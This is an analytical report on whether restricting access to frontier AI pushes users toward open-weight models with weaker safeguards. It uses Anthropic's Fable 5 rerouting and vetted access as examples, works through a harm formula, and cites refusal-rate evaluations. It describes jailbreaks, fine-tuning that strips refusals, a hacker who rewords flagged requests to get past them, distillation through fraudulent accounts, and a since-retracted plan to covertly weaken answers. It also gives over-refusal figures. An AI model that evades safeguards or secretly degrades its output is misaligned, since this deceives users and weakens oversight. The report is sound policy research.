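# Does restricting access to frontier AI drive users to less-safeguarded open models?

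## What counts as restricting access, and where can a restricted user go?

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date. The companies that build them restrict access by training them to refuse some requests, keeping some versions for customers they have checked, and holding some models back for weeks or months. They usually do this to prevent misuse. A model that can find and repair a security flaw in a program can also help someone break into it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies also added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

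Critics of these restrictions point out that a blocked user can switch to another model, including some that anyone can download and run unsupervised. Displacement here means a restricted user's move to another model to do the same task. How much displacement to expect depends on what the provider withheld and which other models were available.

### Closed and open-weight models

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model responds. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send the model text through an app, or from a program through an interface called an API, and get text back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. People often loosely call such models "open source", but few developers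 also publish their training data and code. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a gradient.

Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, check who its customers are, ban abusive ones, and patch or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these controls carries over reliably to a downloaded model. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them off. Users can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing. Thousands of open-weight text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

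Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show why a closed model is easier to withdraw than an open one. In April, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at over 3 million a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

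Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. Its *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, which includes a model released on 1 December 2026, has twelve entries. Ten are Chinese and come from nine developers: Moonshot AI (whose Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first), Tencent, DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi, MiniMax, InclusionAI, Alibaba and Z.ai. The other two are American, Amazon's Ergo in third place and Inkling 2 Small from the startup Thinking Machines. All twelve entries were Chinese in a slightly earlier version of the ranking, *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

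Other Western developers also release significant open models. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo at its launch with Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, and with Meta's Muse Spark Open. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models along with their training data, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. But Chinese developers were already ahead in December 2025, when Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers. An American provider that turns a user away may therefore send that user to a model from a company outside American jurisdiction. How far these models trail the best closed ones is disputed.

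### How providers restrict access

In this report, a restriction is a decision by a provider or government to withhold a model, or some of its capabilities, from some users because of risk, security or law. High prices and full servers also keep people out and can send them elsewhere, but they don't count as restrictions here. For example, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it was short of computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

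Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and has tried nearly every form of restriction.

The simplest restriction is refusal. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, or adds a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the conversation and can block the main model from answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, because it refused some of their test prompts and passed others to a weaker model.

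The main idea in Fable 5's design was rerouting, which means passing a request to a weaker model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on a stronger model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied a good deal between professions. At launch, the company rerouted most requests related to biology and chemistry, harmless or not, so a biologist would see the notice constantly, while a novelist might never see it.

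Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. The margin causes over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. It also means that many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) only unlock requests within the margin, which are mostly harmless. Before launch, participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

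Anthropic also required all Fable 5 traffic, including traffic from business customers, to be retained for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Such monitoring can put users off even when it blocks no requests. Some of the outside testers withheld their private test questions because of the retention rule.

Unlike the others, the distillation classifier is meant to limit the supply of substitute models. Anthropic said it feared that a competitor could copy Fable 5's abilities into a model and release it without safeguards.

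Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard at launch. According to the technical document released with the model, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would make its answers to requests about building frontier AI less effective without telling the user, rather than hand the requests over to another model. Researchers objected that this could spoil their experiments without their knowledge. WinBuzzer (2026), which describes the hidden measure as one against distillation, reports that by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Visibility matters for displacement because a user who sees a notice knows to try elsewhere, while one who unknowingly gets a worse answer may just conclude that the model is bad at the task.

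Under vetted access, a model is closed by default and the provider admits only users it has checked. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but kept it off general sale. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Fortune (2026) reported that the programme's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

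Anthropic continued this arrangement with Fable 5, launching Claude Mythos 5 alongside it for Glasswing members only. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version of Mythos is available to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification programme, while everyone else gets the safeguarded version, Fable 5.2. So vetted and ordinary users may be working with identical weights but different permissions.

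Mythos Preview is also the example of delayed release. The public got a model of the same class nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. The delay was meant to give defenders a head start, but Anthropic did not expect it to last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. In the same post, dated 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, but a week later it judged its own safeguards ready.

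Some restrictions depend on who the user is or where they live. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban on 4 September 2025 to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions. Chinese companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, though RTÉ reported that some people there reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which disguise their location.

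Finally, a government can order a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, a United States export control directive against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July.

These measures leave users in very different positions. A user whose question Fable 5 reroutes still gets an answer, from the model that was Anthropic's best on general sale until Fable 5 launched. A developer in Shanghai whom Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude can't use either company's models, and has a much stronger reason to look for an alternative. Evidence about one kind of restriction may therefore be of little use in judging another.

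### What a blocked user can do

A user who meets a restriction has roughly six choices.

| Choice | Who receives the request | What can still stop a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Try the same provider again: rephrase, apply for vetted access, disguise one's location | The same provider | The same safeguards and monitoring |
| Give up | Nobody | No AI model does the task |
| Use an older or weaker closed model | Usually the same provider | That model's own safeguards, often looser, and the provider's monitoring |
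| Use a rival's closed model | Another closed provider | The rival's safeguards and monitoring |
| Use an open-weight model through a hosting company | The host | Refusals trained into the model, plus any filters and logs the host runs |
| Run an open-weight model on one's own machines | Nobody else | Trained refusals, until the user removes them |

Only the two open-weight routes count as the displacement this report asks about. When a user drops from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic still receives the requests and can still ban the account. Much the same is true of a user who leaves for OpenAI. These moves can still be harmful. Opus 4.6, a Claude model from before the Fable launch, had no classifiers that block cybersecurity requests. But the complaint against restriction is that it pushes people towards weaker safeguards *and* out of anyone's view, and a provider can still see what users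 do when they move between closed models.

Many blocked users don't choose where to go next, because the provider switches them to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's apps switch to an Opus model automatically unless the user turns this off. A user who does turn it off can edit the message and retry, or manually send it to a weaker Claude model. Editing does not always help, because files, search results and stored memory can also trigger the classifiers. Security professionals can apply for verification. Customers who build their own software on the API get only a block by default and have to arrange any fallback themselves. They don't have to use another Claude model, so switching to an open-weight model takes the least effort for them.

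Users of an open-weight model may still be monitored if they reach it through a hosted service instead of running it themselves. Amazon offers both routes for Ergo, so customers can call the model on Amazon's cloud service or download the weights and run them on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Hosted requests pass through Amazon's servers, so Amazon can log and filter them and ban users, as the provider of a closed model can. Hosted customers cannot switch the filters off because they never hold the weights.

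A host cannot keep a banned customer away from a model that other hosts also carry. Artificial Analysis lists 22 hosted offerings of Kimi K3.1 Pro and 30 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though some come from the same company. It lists only one of Tencent's Hy4, from Tencent itself, so users of that offering send their requests to a large Chinese technology company.

Running a model at home or on a company's own servers removes the outside observer, but the hardware is an obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. One of DeepSeek's mid-sized models, with 304 billion, is a 167-gigabyte download, according to Willison (2026). At the same ratio of file size to parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 1.5 terabytes, all of which must fit in fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. This requires a rack of specialised servers. A person with a laptop cannot run the model, but a well-funded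 company, a state or anyone willing to rent the machines can.

Smaller models narrow the difference. In August 2026 Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point below open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. By the same arithmetic, the Qwen model would take up around 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

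## How does the displacement argument run, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

If a model that fits on a gaming graphics card can do a task well enough, a refusal from Anthropic or OpenAI may change only which model does it. Critics of access restrictions build on that possibility. In its strongest form, their argument has six premises:

1. A restriction leaves demand intact. Someone who wants to break into a company's network still wants to after Claude refuses to help.
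2. For many restricted tasks, some open-weight model works nearly as well as the restricted one.
3. Blocked users can find that model, pay for the hardware or hosting it needs, and get it working.
4. Its safeguards are weaker, and often nobody monitors its use.
5. No company or government can take it away, because people around the world already have copies.
6. If the original provider had served these users, its monitoring would have caught many of the malicious ones.

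If the first five conditions are true, a restriction achieves little. To argue that it does harm, a critic also needs the sixth, because no longer being able to observe an attacker does no harm if the provider would never have noticed the attack.

### Who makes the argument

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the most general version of the displacement argument. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, mainly argues against restricting open-weight models themselves, but the reasoning applies to other limits on access. Gomes expects that if people lose access and nobody offers them a supervised alternative, they will use AI without approval more often through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, and turn to providers outside Western regulation. AI use would then move from systems that somebody can at least partly audit to systems with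 hardly any oversight.

Very little of Gomes's evidence is about people who use AI models. Gomes cites a network, broken up by American authorities, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows how far buyers will go to get hardware they have been denied, but those buyers wanted the restricted hardware itself, whereas a user whom Claude refuses has to settle for a different model. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This supports the first premise, since banning the tools evidently didn't end the demand. But the bans were imposed by employers, and the employees may well have been using ordinary closed services such as ChatGPT, with all their safeguards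 and monitoring.

The paper's other main figure is that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025. Supply is plainly ample, but the count doesn't show that anyone went there because they couldn't get access to a closed model. The conclusion also mentions "cross-border API substitution" but gives no data on it.

Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but says that displacement may offset the gain where no supervised alternative exists. Many of Anthropic's restrictions offer such an alternative through rerouting or verification, but its ban on sales to China doesn't. The argument therefore applies much better to country bans than to rerouting.

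Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter that Lawfare publishes, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files and found that he often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it work out the rest. Uren contends that the hacker could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put their effort into securing computer systems instead.

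The step from Claude to Qwen is Uren's judgement, and the article reports no attempt to repeat the attacks with the open model. In the one independent evaluation it cites, the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with the frontier models of the time on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, makes the argument in commercial terms. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a break-in, he wrote in a July post that he saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). He also cited a report that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, though SiliconANGLE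 notes that this is one developer's claim. In another post, he called "woke lobotomized models" the enemy of American competitiveness (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he was using the model's success to argue for a hands-off approach to regulation in general.

Sacks doesn't consider switching to a Chinese open-weight model dangerous in itself. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his view that such a model stops being Chinese once an American company runs it on its own machines, and that the coding startup Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 this way. He objects that restrictions make American companies less competitive, which could be true even if they prevented a great deal of misuse.

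### Three separate claims

Those who make the argument often slide between three claims:

- **Some users move.** At least some of the people whom a restriction blocks go on to do the same task with a less-safeguarded model.
- **Their moving cancels the benefit.** So many move, and the substitute serves them so well, that the restriction prevents almost no harm.
- **Their moving leaves the world worse off.** Total harm is higher than it would have been without the restriction.

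Counting users can show that some move to open models. To show that the restriction's benefit disappears, a critic also has to know what those users accomplish with those models. To show that the restriction leaves the world worse off, the critic has to compare those results with what would have happened on the original service, which nobody can observe directly once the restriction is in place.

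Uren argues that the restrictions don't work, so governments should stop relying on them. Gomes is less consistent. The paper's subtitle says that restriction "May Undermine the Safety It Seeks to Protect", meaning it may leave the world worse off, but in the section on limits and objections Gomes defends only the milder claim that displacement may offset the gain from restriction.

### A simple model of blocked misuse

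Take a batch of misuse attempts that a restriction blocks. If the provider lifted the restriction but kept monitoring its service, monitoring would stop a fraction *m* of them, and the remaining 1 − *m* would do harm. With the restriction in place, a fraction *d*, the diversion share, moves to an open-weight substitute, and the rest stop. Nobody monitors the substitute. It may be less capable, though, so each attempt does on average only a fraction *a* of the harm that it would have done with the restricted model. Dividing the harm with the restriction by the harm without it gives:

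**harm after ÷ harm before = *d* × *a* / (1 − *m*)**

The number of attempts and the harm from each one cancel out, so calculating the ratio requires neither. A ratio below 1 means the restriction reduces harm, a ratio of exactly 1 means displacement cancels the whole benefit, and a ratio above 1 means the restriction increases harm.

The inputs in the cases below are invented for illustration. One unit of harm is the harm a single attempt would cause with the restricted model if nobody stopped it.

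| Illustration | *d* | *a* | *m* | Harm from 100 attempts without the restriction | Harm from 100 attempts with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker substitute, modest monitoring | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 70 | 30 | Falls by about 57% |
| Strong substitute, good monitoring | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50 | 72 | Rises by 44% |
| Strong substitute, almost no monitoring | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 99 | 72 | Falls by about 27% |

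In the top row, half the attackers give up and the rest get a worse tool. In the middle row, most of them switch to a substitute that is nearly as good, and the provider loses monitoring that would have stopped half of them. The bottom row has the same attackers and substitute as the middle row, but the monitoring was nearly useless, so the restriction still helps.

Because neither *d* nor *a* will normally be above 1, a restriction can increase this kind of harm only if monitoring works, and specifically only if *m* is greater than 1 − *d* × *a*. With the strong substitute, monitoring would have to stop more than 28% of attempts, and with the weaker one, more than 70%.

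This is awkward for critics who also think that closed providers' defences are poor. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 of the Addis Ababa hacker's sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that he had authorisation, and carried on. If monitoring is usually that weak, *m* is close to zero, and sending such a person elsewhere loses almost nothing. Critics might still be able to argue that restricting access makes no difference, but not that it makes misuse worse. This evidence is incomplete, though, because a hacker's own files don't show everything the provider did. OpenAI or Anthropic could have banned an account later because of patterns across sessions.

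Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, gives the best reason to expect a higher *m*. A company that sells access to a model can see how customers create accounts and pay, whether they use proxies, and what patterns their queries form, so Stout thinks providers are often best placed to stop abuse cheaply. But Stout also cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic detected the operation only after a large amount of text had left its servers. Distillation on that scale also leaves much clearer traces than a lone hacker, so the episode is a poor guide to *m* for ordinary cybercrime.

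In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) discussed factors that help determine *d*. They asked whether a company could weaken its safeguards without adding to total risk once a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They concluded that, for misuse, this would work only if bad actors knew about the rival's model and could easily switch to it, and they considered both conditions questionable. An attacker may stick with a famous model and never learn that a more compliant one exists. Williams and colleagues thought switching was probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively difficult.

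The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, also notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. It concludes that well-resourced actors account for most of the added misuse risk from such models. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and users can avoid the hardware problem by choosing smaller models or using hosting companies. Still, *d* probably differs a great deal between a state agency and a teenager, and a single average would hide this.

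Williams and colleagues add a further condition, that using two risky models together gives no extra benefit, and they think it unlikely to hold. One model may be good at planning an attack and another at writing the code. For an attacker who would have combined them, losing the frontier model can matter more than comparing the models one at a time suggests, so *a* is lower than it looks. The value of *a* also varies by task, so no single figure covers cybersecurity, let alone AI misuse as a whole. If Uren is right, *a* is already near 1 for routine break-ins, but the evaluation of Kimi 2.5 suggests a lower figure for discovering new vulnerabilities.

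The formula can also account for hosting. If the host of an open-weight model stops a fraction *h* of misuse, the harm after the restriction shrinks by that fraction, and the ratio becomes *d* × *a* × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *m*). The formula needs a term of the same form for blocked attackers who switch to a rival's closed model, with the rival's monitoring in place of the host's.

### What the formula leaves out

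The calculation leaves out legitimate users, although over-refusal means a restriction blocks many of them. A biologist who leaves Fable 5 for an open-weight model may lose time and get worse answers. Accidents can also become more likely, for example if the new model gives bad medical advice or runs a destructive command that a better-safeguarded model would have flagged. These harms could outweigh the benefit of a restriction even if it halves misuse. They could also be trivial if most legitimate users accept the answer from Opus 4.8 and carry on.

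The formula includes whether an attack is stopped but not what the provider learns from it. A provider that sees an attack and fails to stop it may still recognise the method next time or give investigators a lead. When attackers move to open models, that knowledge is lost, and critics can fairly count the loss among the harms of displacement.

Over time, a restriction may also strengthen the substitutes. Customers who leave take their revenue with them, and developers who build tools for an open-weight model make it more useful to others considering a switch. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign governments and companies learned from the American order against Fable 5 that relying on American AI is a risk. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. The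 timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order. The order can have influenced the marketing and perhaps the release date, but not the decision to build the model. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) raises a related worry, that the government could impose a speed limit on American laboratories that their Chinese rivals don't face.

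Economists and policy advisers also disagree about what happens when business does move to open models. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they discourage investment in frontier models. Stout answers with the example of Linux, the free operating system that copied much of what Windows did and became the foundation for Android and much of cloud computing. On this view, customers who still want frontier abilities will keep paying for them. Neither outcome settles whether displacement is harmful. If closed laboratories do lose revenue, they have less to spend on safeguards, but on Ball's account frontier capabilities would also arrive more slowly.

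Access to frontier models can also strengthen their substitutes. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Sacks considers such allegations unproven. If this one is correct, easy access to a frontier model, even through fraudulent accounts, helps produce the open-weight model that later competes with it. Restrictions that make distillation harder would keep *a* lower for longer.

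The formula's result also depends on when attacks are counted. An attack that a restriction delays by eight months counts as stopped if the count is made before the attack happens, and as moved if it is made afterward. The delay may still be valuable if defenders spend those months repairing their software, as Anthropic hoped the members of Project Glasswing would.

### Marginal risk

The displacement argument is based on the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) introduced to the debate over open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much these models add to the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it equally well.

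Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out parts of the analysis. They also assessed two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because they knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with open models, and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The finding on vulnerabilities describes the models of early 2024. Two years later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview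 off general sale because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities.

Critics of restriction ask how much risk a closed frontier model adds when open-weight models already exist. In the formula, serving the blocked attackers adds (1 − *m*) − *d* × *a* units of harm per attempt. If monitoring catches nobody and every blocked attacker switches, this reduces to 1 − *a*, which is how much worse the substitute is. If the substitute is just as good, the closed model adds no risk, so restricting it prevents none. Marginal risk therefore supports a restriction only where the substitutes are worse, either because they are less capable or because fewer attackers can get hold of them and make them work. Where monitoring is effective, the substitutes have to be worse by a wider margin. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warned against assuming that closed release is inherently safer, since its safety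 depends on how good the provider's defences are.

Developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

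The usual objection to marginal risk concerns the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers measure against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with a world that already contains the riskiest models available. Under the second baseline, every new model can look acceptable because it is only slightly riskier than the last, even as the total risk grows. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warned that small marginal risks can add up, though it noted that stronger defences in society could keep the marginal risk low as models improve.

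Displacement arguments nearly always use the baseline that includes existing models. This is reasonable for a company deciding whether a particular refusal prevents harm today, because the company can't undo other developers' releases. If the whole industry uses this baseline, though, the least careful developer sets the standard, because each release of a capable open-weight model weakens other developers' reason for restricting the same capability. Anthropic's answer, quoted in Just Security, is to change what gets released by requiring "safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

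The reasoning also fits deliberate misuse much better than accidents. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so a second one may add little. But Williams and colleagues point out that if a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A company that dropped its safeguards because a rival had none would expose its own users to a danger most of them had not faced before.

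## How much weaker are the safeguards and monitoring on open-weight models?

The displacement argument assumes that blocked users switch to an unmonitored model that refuses fewer requests. Most tests find that open-weight models do refuse less often, but how much less depends on how the user words the request and on whose computer runs the model.

### Openly malicious requests

The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, which published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when they were combined with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack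 Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The result therefore reflects the model's trained refusals, without any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

CAISI's evaluation compared Chinese with American models more than open with closed ones, since one of the four American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights. CAISI also answers to the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That stake is a good reason to look for tests by others, but it can hardly explain a difference between 94% and 8%.

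By mid-2026, at least one Chinese model did much better on this kind of request. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for hacking help, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, gives refusal rates for models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Of 194 directly malicious requests, GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6%, Kimi K3 69.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8% and K2-Horizon itself 58.2%. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Neither comparison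 includes a closed model, and Reflection wrote the test it used for Beam. Still, open-weight developers can evidently train a model to refuse most openly malicious requests.

### Requests that don't state a purpose

In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The safety nonprofit SaferAI also saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

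The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or from attacking a simulated company network. The assessment does not compare its refusal rate with those of closed models, because the institutes tested the American models with their filters off to measure their full abilities.

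There is less evidence outside hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. For models that handle both text and images, *UniSAFE* (2026) found no sign of working safety filters in any open model it tested. The leading commercial models either blocked unsafe requests outright or declined them in words.

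The most detailed comparison so far is *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), which made three separate requests to models about each of 430 known software flaws. The first was to find and explain the flaw, the second was to write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can trigger it, and the third was to write an exploit, which uses it to break in or steal data. Some proofs of concept only crash a program, while others are nearly finished attacks, so three security experts graded each one by how much work an attacker would still have to do. *CyberDualEval* counted all the explanations and the 157 proofs of concept that left an attacker more work as safe, and counted the other 273 and all the exploits as risky.

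| Models | Low-risk proofs of concept refused | High-risk proofs of concept refused | Risky requests completed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Closed: Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| Closed: GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| Open-weight: GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

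*Among the requests whose results the researchers could check automatically.

Across all 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo ten. GLM-5.3 refused none, even though Z.ai had presented it as a careful release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Those safeguards may well catch openly malicious requests like the ones CAISI used, but they blocked no requests for working exploits that didn't mention a crime.

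The closed models in the top row got their perfect record by also refusing between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. Not all closed models were as strict. GPT-5.6 Terra, which is also closed, correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests on a 50-task subset, so someone whom Opus 5.5 turned away would have had a fair chance of getting what they wanted from it. Adding an ordinary reason for the request, such as a lab assignment or a security test for a client, lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's figure to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the reason.

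Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to a weaker model. The models might have refused without the filters, which often acted before the model had a chance to decline. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate. Still, most of the measured protection came from software on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't make users run that software.

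### The same weights on different computers

A refusal rate for an open-weight model therefore depends partly on who runs it. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no extra filters, and also cautions that tests through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results, especially for safeguards.

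A developer that serves its open-weight model through its own app or API has the same controls there as a closed provider. Z.ai also restricted GLM-5.3's sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model for the two weeks before Z.ai released the weights. After the release, anyone Z.ai banned could get the weights elsewhere. Z.ai still has records of the users who stay on its service, but it is a Chinese company, so American investigators can't easily compel it to hand them over.

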